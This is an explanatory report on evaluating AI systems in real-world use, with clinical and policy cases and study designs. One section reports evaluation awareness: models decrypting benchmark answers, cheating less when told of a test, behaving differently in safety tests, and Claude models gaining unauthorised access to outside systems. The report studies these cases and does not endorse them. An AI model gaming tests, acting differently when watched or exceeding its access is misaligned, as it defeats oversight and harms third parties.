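# Evaluating AI systems in real-world use: performance, fairness and ethics

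## What it means to evaluate an AI system in use

Evaluating an AI system in use means finding out how it affects the people who work with it or live with its decisions. This includes predictive systems, such as a score that ranks patients by their risk of infection, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It is a separate subject because developers mostly test AI on fixed sets of questions, and scores on those tests alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

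An AI tool might summarise a doctor's visit for the patient, using a transcript of the conversation to list follow-up appointments and instructions for taking medicines. A researcher evaluating the tool will probably score its summaries. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports this kind of scoring for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, got something wrong in 10% of its summaries, invented something in 42% and left out clinically relevant information in 47%. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale that runs to 7. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still score summaries in much the same way.

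A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool has other concerns. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the University of Michigan, describes a procurement officer who cares about clinicians' time, patients' health and the hospital's costs. A score for summary quality measures none of these, so the tool that scores highest in the researcher's comparison may be the wrong one to buy.

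### The basic terms

An AI *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a transcript into a summary. An AI *system* is the model together with its interface, data feeds, settings and safeguards. Two hospitals can run the same model and have different systems. If one makes a doctor approve every summary and the other sends summaries straight to patients, an invented dose is much more likely to reach a patient in the second hospital.

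*Deployment* means putting a system into operation where its outputs affect real people or decisions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count even partial working operation as deployment, so a pilot on one hospital ward qualifies. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

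The *output* of the visit summariser is a page of text, and the *outcome* is what finally happens to the patient, such as taking the right pills or returning to hospital because of the wrong ones. The outcome also depends on a doctor catching the errors and the patient reading the page, understanding it and acting on it. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* examines the understanding step. Among 341 adults recruited online, readers of a letter by GPT-4 had a median comprehension score of 4, against 2 for readers of a conventional letter. Among 791 medical and nursing students in Turin, the scores were 4 and 3. Comprehension is closer to the outcome than a quality score is, but the participants were volunteers and students, and the study provides little evidence about what discharged patients go on to do.

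A *baseline* is what happens without the system, and an evaluator needs one to measure any effect. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's own notes, are similar to the visit summariser and have been tested in unusually good trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to usual care, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. This does not prove that Nabla is better, because DAX Copilot may still have had a small effect. Without the usual-care group, the researchers could not have known whether a scribe had saved time or the clinic had simply been less busy.

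Time saved is only a partial measure of an AI scribe's effects. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* covers a larger study across several sites, in which clinicians with a scribe spent 13 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half an extra patient a week. A commentary published with the study raised the question of whether patients would be any better off even if those numbers grew. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the savings were probably too small to explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies had linked to scribes. If she is right, a hospital that measured only time saved would miss much of the tool's benefit to its staff.

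An evaluation can address both the researcher's questions and the hospital's. Consultant360 describes a 24-week trial with 66 practitioners that tracked exhaustion, professional fulfilment and time spent on notes, and also rated the quality of the notes.

### Field evaluation and its neighbours

*Field evaluation* means assessing a system with the people, data and workflow of its intended use. Several other activities resemble it, and people often use the names loosely. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the visit summariser.

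| Activity | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark testing | Scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks | A researcher scores summaries of 500 stored transcripts |
| Field evaluation | Assessing a system with the people, data and workflow of its intended use | Half of a clinic's doctors use the tool for three months; the clinic compares their hours and their patients' health with the other half's |
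| Audit | Checking a system systematically against stated claims or standards, often from outside | An outside team tests the vendor's claim that the tool works equally well in Spanish and English |
| Monitoring | Measuring repeatedly after deployment | The hospital counts each week how often doctors correct a summary |
| Impact assessment | Working out, usually in advance, who could gain or lose | Before buying, the hospital considers what a wrong dose could do to a patient who lives alone |
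| Certification | A formal statement that a product or organisation meets set requirements | An accreditor confirms that the hospital has people and rules for overseeing its AI tools |

The activities overlap. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, which can include a field study. An audit can also use field data. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes audits before deployment, which test expected use, from audits afterwards, which examine what a system actually did. When a product team checks its own product, he prefers to call this "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. In *Auditing AI*, Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues start with failures such as hiring software that preferred men, then describe audits that led governments and companies to change what they did.

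Certification is the easiest of these to misread. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced the following month that it was the first health system to earn it. The programme covers governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). It does not certify individual AI products, so a patient in a certified hospital can infer that somebody is responsible for overseeing the visit summariser but not that the summariser works.

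Some evaluations fall between benchmarks and studies of real-world use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators gave the application a prepared set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task, such as planning a meal or a trip.

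NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is worst. A travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing, which used prepared prompts, and 2.36 in field testing with ordinary users. The score rose from 2.29 to 4.29 for a chatbot meant to discuss television series without spoilers, and fell from 6.30 to 2.80 for a meal planner.

Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because the field scores include users' own ratings and some extra questions for the annotators. But averaging only the five annotator questions common to both tests leaves the direction of each change the same (0.72 to 2.13, 2.29 to 2.88, 6.30 to 2.84). A larger limitation is that the field test only approximated real use. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and the testers followed instructions and did not have to act on the output, for example by eating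 the meal.

### Three criteria

An evaluator judges three things about an AI system in use. *Performance* is whether the system helps, compared with the baseline. *Fairness* concerns whom it helps or harms, so the evaluator examines results for each *subgroup*, a part of the affected population such as women over 65. *Ethical acceptability* is whether the system should be used at all, given the rights and interests of the people it affects.

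Performance depends on what somebody wants the system for, so it isn't purely technical. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines it as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A system that meets one criterion can still fail another. For example, a tool that summarises medical visits could save every doctor an hour a day and serve all patients equally well, but record people who never agreed to it.

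### The Michigan programme

The April 2025 white paper by Jabbour and colleagues is the plainest statement of what the field is trying to do. It is about generative AI, though the researchers note that older kinds of AI have the same problems. They organise their advice under five themes.

Evaluation should continue throughout a system's life, with repeated testing from development into deployment. It should cover users, social effects and ethics as well as accuracy, and combine human judgment with automated scoring. People understand context but are slow, expensive and biased in their own ways. A language model used as a judge is fast but tends to give higher scores to certain styles, including its own. Jabbour and colleagues recommend checking such a judge against human ratings and using a different model from the one under test.

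The fourth theme is that evaluation should adapt, because benchmarks become less useful once every model scores near the top or the test questions have leaked into training data. The last theme is safety and sustainability, which includes measuring energy use in a realistic task. A small model may use less energy per word than a large one but more overall if it needs many more exchanges to reach a useful answer.

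For field evaluation in particular, the paper sets three requirements:

- **Metrics that fit the context.** For a diagnostic tool, accuracy is a start, but readmissions and costs may matter more.
- **Attention to unintended impacts.** Evaluators should use data like those the system will meet in practice, and look for differences between subgroups.
- **Attention to workflow.** An output that is one piece of evidence among many affects a decision differently from a draft that a busy person only has to approve.

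The last requirement affects the first, because once an evaluator looks at the whole workflow, the obvious measure is how decisions turn out with and without the system. Jabbour and colleagues suggest investigating this through studies of how practitioners use a tool and through "shadowing studies", in which evaluators see the outputs but nobody acts on them (called *shadow deployment* in this report).

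For the visit summariser, the programme involves more people and takes longer. Engineers can build automated checks, clinicians and administrators know what would count as a benefit, patients know what it is like to receive the summary, and lawyers know the privacy rules. The work also continues after purchase, because hospital practice and patients change, and a model trained on old records may get worse, a problem known as *drift*. Jabbour and colleagues would have the hospital watch for shrinking time savings, worse patient outcomes or a sudden rise in costs.

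Their other case is content moderation, where social media companies use AI to find posts that break their rules among tens of millions of messages a day. Accuracy is again only part of the evaluation. A very accurate model is useless on a live platform if it runs too slowly, while a fast but inaccurate one floods human moderators with false alarms or lets abuse through. The two kinds of error also affect different people. Missed posts can lead to harassment, while wrongful removals can disproportionately silence marginalised groups. Repeated exposure to extreme material also damages moderators' mental health, so one sensible measure is how often they have to view it.

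Moderation also lacks a right answer, which medical summaries mostly have. People disagree about what is offensive, and the targets of a slur may judge it more harshly than bystanders do. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that evaluators must come from different backgrounds and include people the content harms.

All of this is sound advice, but it leaves out the hard part, which is how to make the trade-offs. The paper says that evaluators should weigh the risks of moderation against each other, but gives no rule for deciding, for example, how many wrongly deleted posts are worth one threat caught in time. It tells hospitals that setting thresholds for changes in performance is crucial, but doesn't set any. Suppose one summariser saves more time and another works better for patients with limited English. A hospital that followed the paper would discover this difference, which is more than a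 benchmark would reveal, but it still wouldn't know which summariser to buy. The two cases also only illustrate how an evaluation might go, and neither reports one that took place.

### How rare field evidence is

The scribe trials give a flattering picture of how often anyone does this work. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, reviewed 112 papers on agentic AI (systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal) for social purposes such as disaster response, public health and government. The papers date from 2015 to 2026, most of them from 2023 or later. Sorted by main type of evaluation, they look like this:

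| Type of evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 |
| Simulation | 30 |
| Offline benchmark | 12 |
| User study | 11 |
| Field study | 5 |
| Other (literature reviews, mixed methods) | 18 |

Fewer than 5% of the papers are field studies. Including every paper that reports a deployment or small-scale test raises the count to 28, or a quarter of the total. This share is slightly lower among the later papers (25%) than the earlier ones (28%).

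These counts are approximate. Two language models did most of the coding from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any field test that the abstract left out. In a sample of 50 papers weighted towards difficult cases, the model that supplied most of the labels agreed with a human coder on evaluation type 74% of the time. The review also excluded commercial systems without a clear social aim, so it doesn't cover what companies test privately. Still, the coding would have to be very wrong for field studies to be common in this literature.

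Most of the papers also do not specify where the system would operate. Nemkova and colleagues found no geographic setting in 82 of the 112, and another 16 claimed only a broad or global scope. None of the 47 papers on systems for institutions and social policy named a particular country, city or population, even though local law and politics matter a great deal in those areas. Without a setting, an evaluator cannot say whose workflow to study or what baseline to use. Naming a setting does not seem to be enough to get a system tested, though. Of the papers that gave some geography, 29% reported a deployment or test, compared with 25% of the rest, a difference well within chance.

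## Why laboratory results may not hold in use

People mostly judge AI systems by their benchmark scores because so little field evidence is available. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that these scores, which research groups first used to compare models, now appear in marketing, purchasing guidelines and policy debates. They also cite Rauh and colleagues, who found that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

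The argument against relying on scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score supports a claim about how a system performs under the conditions of the test.
2. Use differs from the test in its inputs, users, workflow and timing.
3. Those differences change what happens to people.
4. So a score alone does not justify deployment.

The premises are factual claims, and any of them could be false of a particular system.

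### What a score measures

The first premise depends on the test measuring what people think it measures. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion somebody draws from a measurement. There are several kinds, and a test can have one while lacking another.

A test has *construct validity* if its score reflects the *construct* it is meant to measure and not something else. A construct is a concept that can't be observed directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Evaluators measure it through *indicators*, which are things they can count or rate, such as correct answers to maths problems. Some maths benchmarks fall short of construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence that scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

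*Ecological validity* means that the test resembles the conditions of use. A medical licensing exam lacks it when used to test a health chatbot for the public, because exam questions supply the relevant symptoms, whereas a member of the public may not know which symptoms matter.

A test score has *criterion validity* if it predicts something people care about outside the test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied tests for bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a program. The scores did not reliably predict how biased a finished application, such as a hate speech detector, would be.

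*Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people act on the measurements. Suppose a company measures demeaning text in order to block it. Wallach and colleagues warn that the filter might also block useful answers to people from the groups it is meant to protect, for example when they ask for help writing about their own lives.

Many of these failures start before anyone writes a test question. Wallach and colleagues borrow a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. Their main example is a developer who wants to know how much a chatbot demeans social groups.

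| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the concept | All social groups and all senses of "demeaning" |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The number of times an answer uses certain patterns, such as likening a group to animals or a disease, about women, people over 40 or people with disabilities |
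| Instrument | The procedure for measuring | Written guidelines, trained annotators who mark each pattern, and a rule for adding up the marks |
| Measurements | The results | A number for each answer |

The framework is useful because it separates disagreements about the systematised concept from disagreements about the instrument. A disabled person might object that the definition of the concept ignores the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", and they don't need to read code to make that objection. An auditor might find a bug in the instrument that leaves one pattern out of the total, which can be fixed without changing the definition.

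Developers often go from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping. Neither specifies how stereotypes appear in text, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Scores on such tests are therefore hard to interpret, even under test conditions.

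The four levels don't specify whose conversations the developer should measure, which matters a great deal for field evaluation. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, extend the framework to require evaluators to define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. For example, a count of demeaning answers to prompts that researchers invented may reveal little about a chatbot for teenagers.

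### How use differs from the test

Conditions in use can differ from those in the laboratory in many ways at once. *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, by the radiologist Suvrankar Datta, describes a private hospital in South Delhi where engineers and doctors spent two years building a system to read chest X-rays. It reached 95% accuracy on their test data. They then deployed it at a primary health centre in rural Sonipat, a district north of Delhi.

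The X-ray machine there was older and its images were grainier. Patients had a different mix of diseases, including tuberculosis and work-related lung disease. The centre also had no radiologist, which was why it was given the system. Within weeks the system was producing wrong reports, and nobody on site could recognise the errors. A research team eventually checked the reports, found them very poor and shut the project down.

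Datta names neither the system nor the hospital, and calls the story "not a completely hypothetical scenario", so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is. It does show why better test data would have been only a partial fix. If the team had tried the system on a few hundred images from Sonipat, they would probably have noticed the drop in accuracy, but no set of images would have shown them that nobody was there to catch the remaining errors.

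Timing matters too, since no test before release can rule out later drift.

### Whether the differences change what happens

The third premise needs evidence, since a system could still work well under new conditions. An early and much-discussed case is Epic's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is the largest American supplier of electronic health records, and the alert was supposed to warn staff early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

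Their main measure was the chance that the system gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the system flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original version's accuracy fell to about chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The score had apparently been picking up the doctors' suspicions, and a warning is not much use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. Both studies measured predictions,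 and neither shows how many patients were harmed.

A randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford comes closer to measuring outcomes, because it recorded people's decisions. Andrew Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes one scenario about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to A&E. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

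Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

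So most of the models' knowledge never reached the user. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different advice. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users could not tell which were which. The researchers add that simulated conversations also failed to predict these problems. This is a problem for developers, because simulated patients are the obvious cheap substitute for real ones.

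The figures for choosing the right action deserve more attention than they usually get. The models alone chose correctly only a little over half the time, so a benchmark that tested only diagnosis would have greatly overstated their performance. Accuracy was about 12 points lower for people using the models than for the models alone, compared with a gap of 60 points for naming the condition. Naming a disease and knowing whether to call an ambulance are different abilities, and the second matters more to a patient.

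The trial has two limitations. First, it tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which all date from 2024 and are far behind current models. A newer model might ask better questions and so help a user who doesn't know what to mention, but only a repeat of the trial with current models would show whether it does. Second, the participants were healthy volunteers reading about somebody else's symptoms. A person with a real headache knows more about it than the scenario contains, but may also be frightened or confused.

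The third premise therefore holds in some important cases, but not always. Some systems have helped people in field trials, as the next section describes. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the differences *can* change what happens and that we can't tell from the score when they will.

### A strong score that leaves the question open

The conclusion that laboratory results may not hold in use is harder to accept when a system performs well. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced a study in *Science* in October, describes such a system, MAI-DxO. It worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It had to ask for information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in, which is much closer to a doctor's work than answering exam questions.

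MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the published cases, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). It also outperformed physicians on a set of more typical emergency cases, by 80% to 47%, which suggests that its lead wasn't only due to the published cases being unusually hard and favouring a system with encyclopaedic knowledge.

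This remarkable result deserves to be taken seriously even though it comes from a simulation. If the system would do half as well in a hospital, some patients miss out on a correct diagnosis with every month of delay. But the study doesn't settle whether a hospital should deploy it. The physicians worked individually, while a real hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study also didn't measure treatment or recovery. And the simulated cases supplied the information the system asked for, whereas the Oxford study showed that a lot can be left out when the information has to come from a person.

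Microsoft next plans to run a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The system's high score is a good reason to run the study soon, but it can't replace the study.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a sepsis score, a modern language model can detect signs that a situation might be artificial, and may then act differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness* or *test awareness*. It means that testing a model can itself create a difference between how the model behaves in tests and in use.

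When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its capability score can be misleading. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp isn't meant to measure that skill, so the score lost construct validity.

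The bigger worry is about safety tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Testers therefore have hardly any observations of the model when it doesn't suspect a test. Good behaviour in the test is evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it may be being tested, and the test can't show how far that carries over to ordinary use.

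A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses a second figure that is closer to behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states, on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse. The objection is fair, because without the direction nobody knows which way to correct the results.

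In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether telling a model that it is in a benchmark changes how often it cheats. The test used a task where the model could cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative.

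*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed when the researchers named the wrong purpose.

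The findings may conflict less than they appear to. Peralice's added line announced a test and also hinted at what it measured. Perhaps a model's behavior depends on what it infers the testers want to see. If so, hiding the signs of a test would not be enough, because a model that infers the wrong thing from an ambiguous task could still behave differently than it usually does. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible reading.

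Hsu and Arnesen's result also shows that evaluators can't correct for real-world use by subtracting a few points from every test score. The Oxford participants did far worse than the models alone, while OpenAI's agents did better in use than in tests. NIST's pilot, described in the previous section, found changes in both directions among just three applications. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a test score alone how much performance will change in use, or in which direction.

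A model can mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, so such cases are rare. But a model's belief about whether a situation is real can still matter outside the laboratory.

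### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful. Because the tasks are fixed, a developer can compare this month's version of a model with last month's. Benchmark tests also harm no patients, and they are quick, whereas a field trial can take so long that the vendor has replaced the model before the results appear.

Benchmarks are also usually cheap, though less so than they used to be. Weidinger and colleagues write that researchers could run older language tests on a laptop in a few hours. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, covered 30 models in 2022. Testing the commercial models cost $38,000 in fees, and testing the open ones took 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. A large trial in several hospitals may still cost more.

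Laboratory scores can sometimes predict results in use. In NIST's pilot, the travel planner scored best with both prepared prompts and ordinary users, although the other two applications swapped rankings. Three applications are too few to support a general conclusion. It is safer to say that a bad score is often more informative than a good one. A chatbot that cannot recognise gallstones from a complete description is unlikely to do so from a vague one, so a hospital can reject it without a trial.

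Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current tests "kind of work" and that everybody uses them. They answer that this is no longer enough now that people are deploying generative AI so widely. That answer is a little too broad, because a rough test may be good enough for choosing a tool that suggests film titles, and demanding full validation there would only waste money. Their own remark that high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence is a better guide to how much validation a test needs.

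Weidinger and colleagues ask how other industries came to trust their tests, and draw three lessons from drug testing, aviation and road transport.

Early tests should measure what matters in real-world use. Drug developers run laboratory studies before they involve patients, and aircraft designers start with simulations. These tests are valuable because they track real dangers, but some harms still appear only after release. An American database of reported side effects helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosing for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Reports can also improve the next round of early tests. When a database of medical device failures revealed problems that differed by race, the authorities issued guidance on including more diverse patients in trials.

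Evaluators should keep revising what they measure. Governments first tried to make roads safer by targeting bad drivers with licences and drink-driving laws. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and how well a car protects the people inside. European rules later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. As the meaning of a "safe car" changed, so did the tests. Similarly, an AI developer who learns that users misunderstand code that runs correctly could add a test of whether people can read it.

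Testing on this scale needs institutions with money, shared tools and the power to act on the results. After the American road safety law of 1966, a federal agency set standards, monitored cars and forced recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres. In a later report, the agency itself estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. That figure includes some years before the law, so it doesn't measure the effect of testing alone.

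Datta complains that regulators treat AI like a drug that they test once, certify and release. This leaves out the reporting of side effects after approval, which is the part of drug regulation that Weidinger and colleagues want AI to copy. Datta also wants AI to be checked continuously, so they disagree about drug regulation more than about AI.

The analogy is also weaker because a drug has an approved use and a crash test can rely on a fairly stable idea of a crash, while people use a general chatbot for almost anything. The same question can also produce different answers, and a conversation may continue for months. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can test every use, and suggest starting where the risks are highest, such as medicine, law, education and finance. This is sensible for a product with one job, like the visit summariser, but harder to apply to a general chatbot,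 because the same person may ask it about both recipes and chest pain.

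## Measuring performance in use

An AI system's performance in use is how much it changes outcomes compared with the baseline. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 patients return to hospital within a month when doctors write the instructions themselves, and 25 do when the visit summariser drafts them. The system's performance on that outcome is five fewer returns per 1,000 patients.

A system's *efficacy* is its effect under good conditions, with trained users who do what the researchers ask. Its *effectiveness* is its effect in ordinary practice, where some users are rushed or sceptical and others never log in. The difference between the two depends partly on how people use the system. A developer deciding whether to pursue an idea may want to know the system's efficacy first, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know its effectiveness.

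### From output to outcome

An effect can shrink at every step between a system's output and the outcome. Suppose a system gives good advice for 90% of the patients who need it, staff read 80% of that advice and follow half of what they read, and following it helps a third of the time. Then 12% of the patients who needed advice benefit. Giving good advice for every patient who needs it would raise this to only 13%, while persuading staff to follow everything they read would double it to 24%.

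The benefit of an AI system can be lost very early, if people hardly use it. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, report two trials in which some American primary school pupils were given set times to work alone on an AI reading platform. Nearly half of them never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Even a good platform couldn't have taught them much in that time.

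Shadow deployment, which a later section covers, can measure only the quality of the output.

### What an alarm means at different sites

Many predictive systems raise an alarm when they detect a condition. Five measures describe how well they do it:

- *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
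- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right.
- *Negative predictive value* is the share of all-clears that are right.

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 people. The condition affects 1% of people at one hospital and 10% at the other.

| | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
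| True alarms | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| People without the condition | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080 (8.3%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |
| Negative predictive value | 8,910 of 8,920 (99.9%) | 8,100 of 8,200 (98.8%) |

Staff at the first hospital deal with 11 false alarms for every true one, and may reasonably start to ignore them. At the second hospital, half the alarms are right. The software is identical, so a hospital can't rely on the positive predictive value that a vendor measured somewhere else. It should estimate its own prevalence and recalculate:

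positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. At 1% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would increase the share of correct alarms only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Raising specificity to 98.5% would increase that share to 38%, because false alarms come from the large healthy majority.

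Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show these differences. The system is 90% accurate at both hospitals. At the first, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would miss every case.

Recalculating for a new prevalence assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. Grainy X-rays or less severely ill patients can make a disease harder to detect, so the new site should also test the system on its own cases. Even at a single site, error rates can differ between groups of patients, as the next section explains.

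### Finding out what would have happened anyway

The baseline should be current practice, because the decision is usually whether to adopt a system or carry on as before. Current practice may already include AI. If half the doctors in a clinic paste their notes into a public chatbot, comparing the visit summariser with doctors who use no AI would probably exaggerate how much the clinic would gain.

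Evaluators can't observe the same patients both with and without a system, so they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They commonly use four study designs to do this.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Measure outcomes at a site before and after it adopts the system | Whether outcomes changed | Something else changed at the same time, such as staffing or the season |
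| Individual randomisation | Assign each patient, student or task at random to the system or to usual practice | The average effect on individuals | Spillover, as when a doctor applies what the system taught them to patients in the comparison group |
| Cluster randomisation | Assign whole groups, such as clinics, classes or all of one doctor's patients | The average effect when a whole group has the system | With few groups, chance differences between them can look like an effect |
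| Stepped wedge | Start every site without the system, then switch sites over in random order | The effect during a rollout that will reach everyone | More sites have the system in later months, so a general trend can look like an effect |

In a stepped wedge trial with eight clinics, two might switch to the visit summariser each month. This suits a health service that has promised the tool to everyone but can't install it everywhere at once. Evaluators have to compare clinics within the same month, or they may credit the summariser with an improvement that was happening everywhere.

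A cluster trial, which randomises whole groups, provides less information than a trial that randomises the same number of people individually, because people in the same group resemble each other. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. In a trial that randomises 30 teachers with 80 students each, if a tenth of the variation in grades lies between teachers, the divisor is 8.9, and the 2,400 students provide about as much information as 270 students randomised individually.

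Companies often compare heavy users of a product with light users, but this gives much weaker evidence than any randomised design. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less. But keen pupils may practise more and also do better in tests, even without Goblins. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never used the system. This *intention-to-treat* analysis measures the effect of offering the system.

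### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides some of the strongest evidence that an AI system works in practice. In standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial's AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or the standard one. Individual randomisation suits screening because a radiologist can't easily apply the AI's advice about one woman's mammogram to another's.

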